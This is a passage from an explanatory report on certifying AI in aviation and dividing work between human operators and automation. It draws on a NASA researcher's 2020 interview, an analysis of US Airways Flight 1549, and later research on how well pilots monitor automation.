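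Certification moved more slowly. In January 2025, Neogi (2025) was still asking in *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation* what evidence would be enough to show that a machine-learning component meets its requirements. Morris and Brat (2025) write in *R and D on Complex Autonomous Systems Assurance* that conventional systems have an established path to certification, but that for AI-enabled systems "it is not clear if a path exists". They propose to create one by carefully modifying industry standards, with help from regulators.

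In July 2025, Neogi and Cofer sounded more confident at an AIAA panel in Las Vegas. Aerospace America's *Myths Busted! AI Systems Are Not Inherently Unsafe* reported that the panel rejected the ideas that aircraft with AI would need entirely new assurance methods and that no tools exist to monitor AI in real time. The panel's position is compatible with modifying existing standards, but it doesn't settle how much evidence is enough. Cofer named unintended behaviour as the main danger and called for more validation data. More data would help with the conditions it covers but could still miss rare ones.

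Companies seeking certification had reason to be cautious about AI in 2026. Reliable Robotics is automating the Cessna Caravan, a small cargo and passenger aircraft, with conventional algorithms. On a San Diego panel covered in Aerospace America's *AI Assurance and the Future of Aviation Operations*, the company's vice president Brandon Suarez called AI that has to be certified "basically a non‑starter for a startup company" because there were no rules or standards to follow. Anna Dietrich, a standards consultant on the panel, again raised the idea of certifying autonomous systems through training and experience, as regulators do with pilots. She said the hardest part was proving to be deciding how reliable the systems must be, since there is no agreed figure even for people.

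Runtime assurance has more experimental support, including from outside NASA. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. Its developers used FRET to formalise 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and gripping in the right place, then deliberately introduced faults, which the runtime monitors detected. But the physical robot had problems with some requirements that it had seemed to meet in simulation. Farrell and colleagues still regard the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

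## Public statements on dividing work between people and automation

Davies discussed human-machine teaming, a major concern at the 2016 workshop, in her interview with Fierce Electronics. A listing on Fierce Sensors dates the interview to 15 December 2020, when she was deputy project manager of SWS. All her remarks below come from this interview, which is the best evidence of her own views because her later papers on the subject have many authors.

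Davies said that people "are not great monitors" because they get bored and distracted easily. Machines are bad at detecting that a situation differs subtly from earlier ones, and at choosing what to do once the environment has changed. The question for NASA was which division of labour would maintain or improve safety.

### Inner and outer loops

A control loop repeatedly measures something, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. On an aircraft the loops are nested, and each takes its target from the one outside it. For example, in the slow outer loop, a pilot might choose a new heading to avoid a thunderstorm. The autopilot works out how steeply to bank to reach that heading, and a fast inner loop moves the panels on the wings to reach the bank angle and hold it against gusts.

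Davies said that automation was proving better at more and more inner-loop functions, such as keeping a vehicle stable, especially after a control surface fails and the aircraft no longer responds as the pilot expects. She said people were taking on more of the outer-loop functions, which allowed them to handle more complex missions. She expected that software would offer operators more help and suggestions, but that people would still decide where to go and what to do, especially when something went wrong.

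### Three operators and nine vehicles

In m:N operations, m operators manage N vehicles, and the goal is fewer operators and more vehicles. Davies said that in 2020 large drones often needed three operators per vehicle, while people were discussing swarms in which one operator might handle up to three vehicles on average. NASA's Human-Autonomy Teaming Laboratory at Ames works on interfaces that let a ground team share control of a group of vehicles. Summer Brandt of SWS co-leads the lab.

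Davies suggested that three operators managing nine vehicles divide the work by function instead of taking three vehicles each. One operator would handle normal flight and the mission, another would handle takeoffs and landings, and the third would only troubleshoot.

An example with invented figures, not Davies's, shows the benefit and drawback of this arrangement. If each vehicle needs help 2% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that none of the nine needs help is 0.98⁹, or 83.4%, and the chance that exactly one does is 9 × 0.02 × 0.98⁸, or 15.3%. Two or more therefore need help at once about 1.3% of the time, or six minutes in an eight-hour shift, and the troubleshooter has to choose between them.

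If each operator had three vehicles, one of the operators would face two or more problems at once only about 0.35% of the time. But about a sixth of the time, an operator would be dealing with a vehicle in trouble while looking after two others. Davies's arrangement removes that distraction, but vehicles in trouble may have to wait for the troubleshooter.

The queue could be much longer if the problems share a cause, such as weather. Suppose a storm covers the area 2% of the time and gives each vehicle a 50% chance of needing help, while problems in good weather are rare enough to keep its overall chance at 2%. Four or more vehicles would then need help at once about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 0.002% if the problems were independent. A team that copes easily on ordinary days could be overwhelmed in the storm, which would be hard to predict from the average alone.

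According to *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, 2025), such teams need displays that give operators enough to do to stay alert, but not so much that they fall behind. Team members also need the same data at the same time and a way to pass tasks to one another. In 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration was already allowing some m:N operations with small drones, but only through case-by-case waivers.

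### Flight 1549

When the interviewer asked where human abilities would remain essential, Davies cited US Airways Flight 1549. On 15 January 2009, the aircraft hit a flock of geese at about 2,800 feet after leaving LaGuardia airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. Captain Sullenberger ditched in the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

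Davies said that the crew quickly judged both nearby airports to be out of reach. Later simulations put the odds of reaching either one lower "than we prefer", so the crew "probably made the right decision". The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, ran those simulations with Airbus and others in April 2009. NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gives these results:

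| Runway | Usable runs | Successful landings |
|---|---|---|
| LaGuardia, runway 13 | 7 | 5 |
| LaGuardia, runway 22 | 6 | 2 |
| Teterboro, runway 19 | 2 | 1 |

All eight successful pilots knew beforehand what was going to happen and turned towards the airport immediately. The real crew had to work out how much thrust they had lost and then choose what to do. The investigators made only one run that allowed 35 seconds for this, trying for runway 13, and the landing failed. Simple arithmetic supports the result. An A320 gliding at its best speed descends about 1,600 feet per minute, so it would lose over 900 feet in 35 seconds, about a third of the height at which the birds struck.

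A real attempt to return to LaGuardia also carried risks that a simulation did not. The direct route crossed Manhattan, and the captain called turning back "an irrevocable choice". The NTSB concluded that ditching gave the best chance of survival, a firmer conclusion than Davies's "probably".

She was less accurate about the checklist. She said that the crew had to shorten it and missed a few items, and that automation does checklists very well. The crew completed only about a third of it. Airbus had designed the three-page checklist for engine failures above 20,000 feet, where there is time to try several restarts. The crew got through most of the first part, on restarting the engines, but never began the other two, so they missed the instructions on the best gliding speed, the flap setting for ditching and the angle at which to touch the water.

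Davies also said that an accident investigation board had lengthened the checklist after an earlier water landing. The NTSB attributes the change to Airbus, which added the ditching steps in 2005 after crews in other accidents had trouble switching between procedures.

A computer working through the same checklist in order might have done no better, partly because the checklist required waiting 30 seconds for an engine to relight and another 30 with the engine switches off. The captain's most valuable step was to immediately start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, which was further down the checklist than the crew ever got. This kept the flight controls in their normal mode, with automatic protection against a stall. The NTSB recommended checklist guidelines that considered adding exits, such as an instruction to skip ahead if the aircraft is below 3,000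 feet. Software could follow such an instruction instantly, but only if someone had foreseen the need for it.

The flight also gives some support to Davies's view of inner loops. The captain had trouble holding his intended speed, partly because of stress and workload, and in the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that keeps a proper margin above the stall. The ground-proximity alerts probably suppressed the low-speed warning. The stall protection let him pull the stick all the way back without losing control, but it also weakened his final attempts to raise the nose. Airbus's training did not cover this effect, and pilots need to know how software will change their commands even when it does the stabilising.

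### Practice and awareness

The crew had never practised this emergency. In US Airways' simulator training, both engines failed at 25,000 feet and one always restarted, so nobody had to ditch. The captain credited his training in fundamentals, such as keeping control of the aircraft, and he used those skills on every flight. Someone who oversees nine automated vehicles and steps in only when one goes wrong may lack those skills and may not know enough about what the vehicle was doing to make a good decision. This is the main objection to Davies's division of work. Her own point about boredom adds to it, because somebody has to stay alert enough to notice when the automation fails.

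In December 2025, AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, reported on tests that Reliable Robotics ran with NASA. It suggested that in many routine operations pilots may oversee the aircraft instead of controlling it by hand, which would let them concentrate on strategy and contingencies. Aerospace America reported that in a 2023 demonstration, the company's Cessna flew with its pilot 50 miles away.

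Amy Pritchett, who heads aerospace engineering at Penn State University, argued against this kind of role at an AIAA conference, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). She said that pilots can delegate authority to a machine but remain responsible for the outcome under American rules. They must then catch a rare failure in time and take over in a situation they seldom practise, while their hands-on skills fade. She would give automation the dull jobs, such as routine radio calls and system checks, and keep pilots flying.

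Her proposal is compatible with Davies's on an aircraft like the A320, where software prevents a stall and the pilot still steers. It is much harder to reconcile with m:N operations, because one person cannot steer several vehicles by hand. Operators would have to keep up their skills in some other way, perhaps in simulators, but a simulator course can easily omit the emergency that later occurs, as the training before Flight 1549 did.

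Research since the interview also qualifies Davies's remark that people are poor monitors. Pritchett cited a 1951 National Research Council report for the same claim, but Neogi and colleagues point out that the report called people poor *passive* monitors, and they argue that bad results may come from the design of the task. Training may also help, and NASA researchers have identified the skills pilots need to anticipate what will happen next and developed a way to measure whether an online tutorial improves those skills.

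Monitoring can also fail for reasons other than boredom. Pritchett's group simulated a day of drone deliveries with five vehicles, 60 flights and one deteriorating battery. None of the monitoring arrangements detected the battery problem perfectly, and boredom cannot explain the misses because the workers were simulated too. Accuracy depended on who had which information and when they checked it, and monitoring added to everyone's workload.

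Neogi and colleagues object more broadly to dividing tasks by listing what people and machines each do best. If designers give the machine everything it does well, the person gets the remaining tasks and may lack the awareness to do them, which they say "sets the human up for failure". This counts against a simple reading of Davies's argument, in which people and machines each take the jobs that suit them, but less against her example of nine vehicles, where the troubleshooter has a coherent job. That person would still need some way of following a flight before it went wrong.

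Practice would not help pilots with some failures. Neogi and colleagues say it is unclear what a pilot could do if the software controlling the rotors of an eight-rotor aircraft failed catastrophically. An inner control loop like this has to be reliable without human intervention, which makes its assurance more important.

Good evidence supports keeping people to handle abnormal situations. Neogi and colleagues cite a 2013 study of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions were a threat in 55% of them, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Pritchett said something technical goes wrong on about 20% of normal airline flights, and pilots usually deal with it quietly. But these pilots fly regularly, so their record is weak evidence of how well an occasional supervisor would do.

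In the NASA report *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation*, Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues (2025) call for research on how new divisions of work affect safety and on whether people in human-machine teams can still handle unforeseen dangers. Davies did not co-write that report, but she did co-write the 2024 paper by Prinzel and colleagues, which lists m:N control and changes in people's roles among the barriers to the future airspace and similarly warns that these changes may put new burdens on human-machine teams.

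### Machines and unfamiliar situations

Davies's claim about machines and novelty still had support from aviation researchers in 2025 and 2026. Neogi and colleagues warn that a machine-learning component may stop meeting its specification outside the conditions it was trained for. According to Aerospace America, Pritchett said that most autonomous systems cannot recognise their own limits and call for help. Unless the vehicles could reliably signal when they needed help, a troubleshooter would have to watch all nine instead of waiting for a call.

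One project that Neogi and colleagues describe is a small example of this difficulty. Researchers trained a program to learn when a pilot wanted a warning about position errors during landing. The program gave fewer false alarms when the researchers let it learn separate tolerances for different phases of the flight. It could learn the tolerances, but the researchers gave it a way to treat the phases differently.

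Davies was describing the machines of 2020, and none of this measures how well the most capable AI models of 2026 recognise an unfamiliar situation. Establishing a general limit on machines would need stronger evidence than these examples. In an aircraft, though, the ability would have to be dependable, and Graydon and colleagues still list the assurance of AI components as a research need.

### Cars and aircraft

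The interviewer suggested that aviation was ahead of the car industry in autonomy and asked what carmakers could learn from it. Davies replied that she had heard people call each industry the leader. Aviation has a long tradition of highly automated systems. An aircraft also costs far more than a car, and an accident can kill far more people and cost far more money, so civil aviation has adopted rigorous rules for safety assurance. She thought both industries were making similar advances, but only where society was willing to accept the risk, and that "we both learn a lot when we talk to each other".

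She had a chance for such a conversation the day after the interview appeared, during her panel at AutonomousTech Innovation Week (2020). Speakers at the online conference included people from Toyota and the self-driving truck company TuSimple.

Davies did not name a specific lesson for either industry. Her point about monitoring applies to both, since a driver watching an automated car can get as bored as a pilot. But a driver may have only a second or two to recover, while the crew of Flight 1549 had three and a half minutes, so a plan that relies on a person to take over could work in an aircraft but be useless in a car.

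Her remark about accepting risk resembles a 2025 proposal by Neogi and colleagues. They suggest introducing new kinds of human-machine teams first in work such as hurricane relief and fighting wildfires, where the public benefit could justify more risk, and collecting data there to find problems before they cause accidents.
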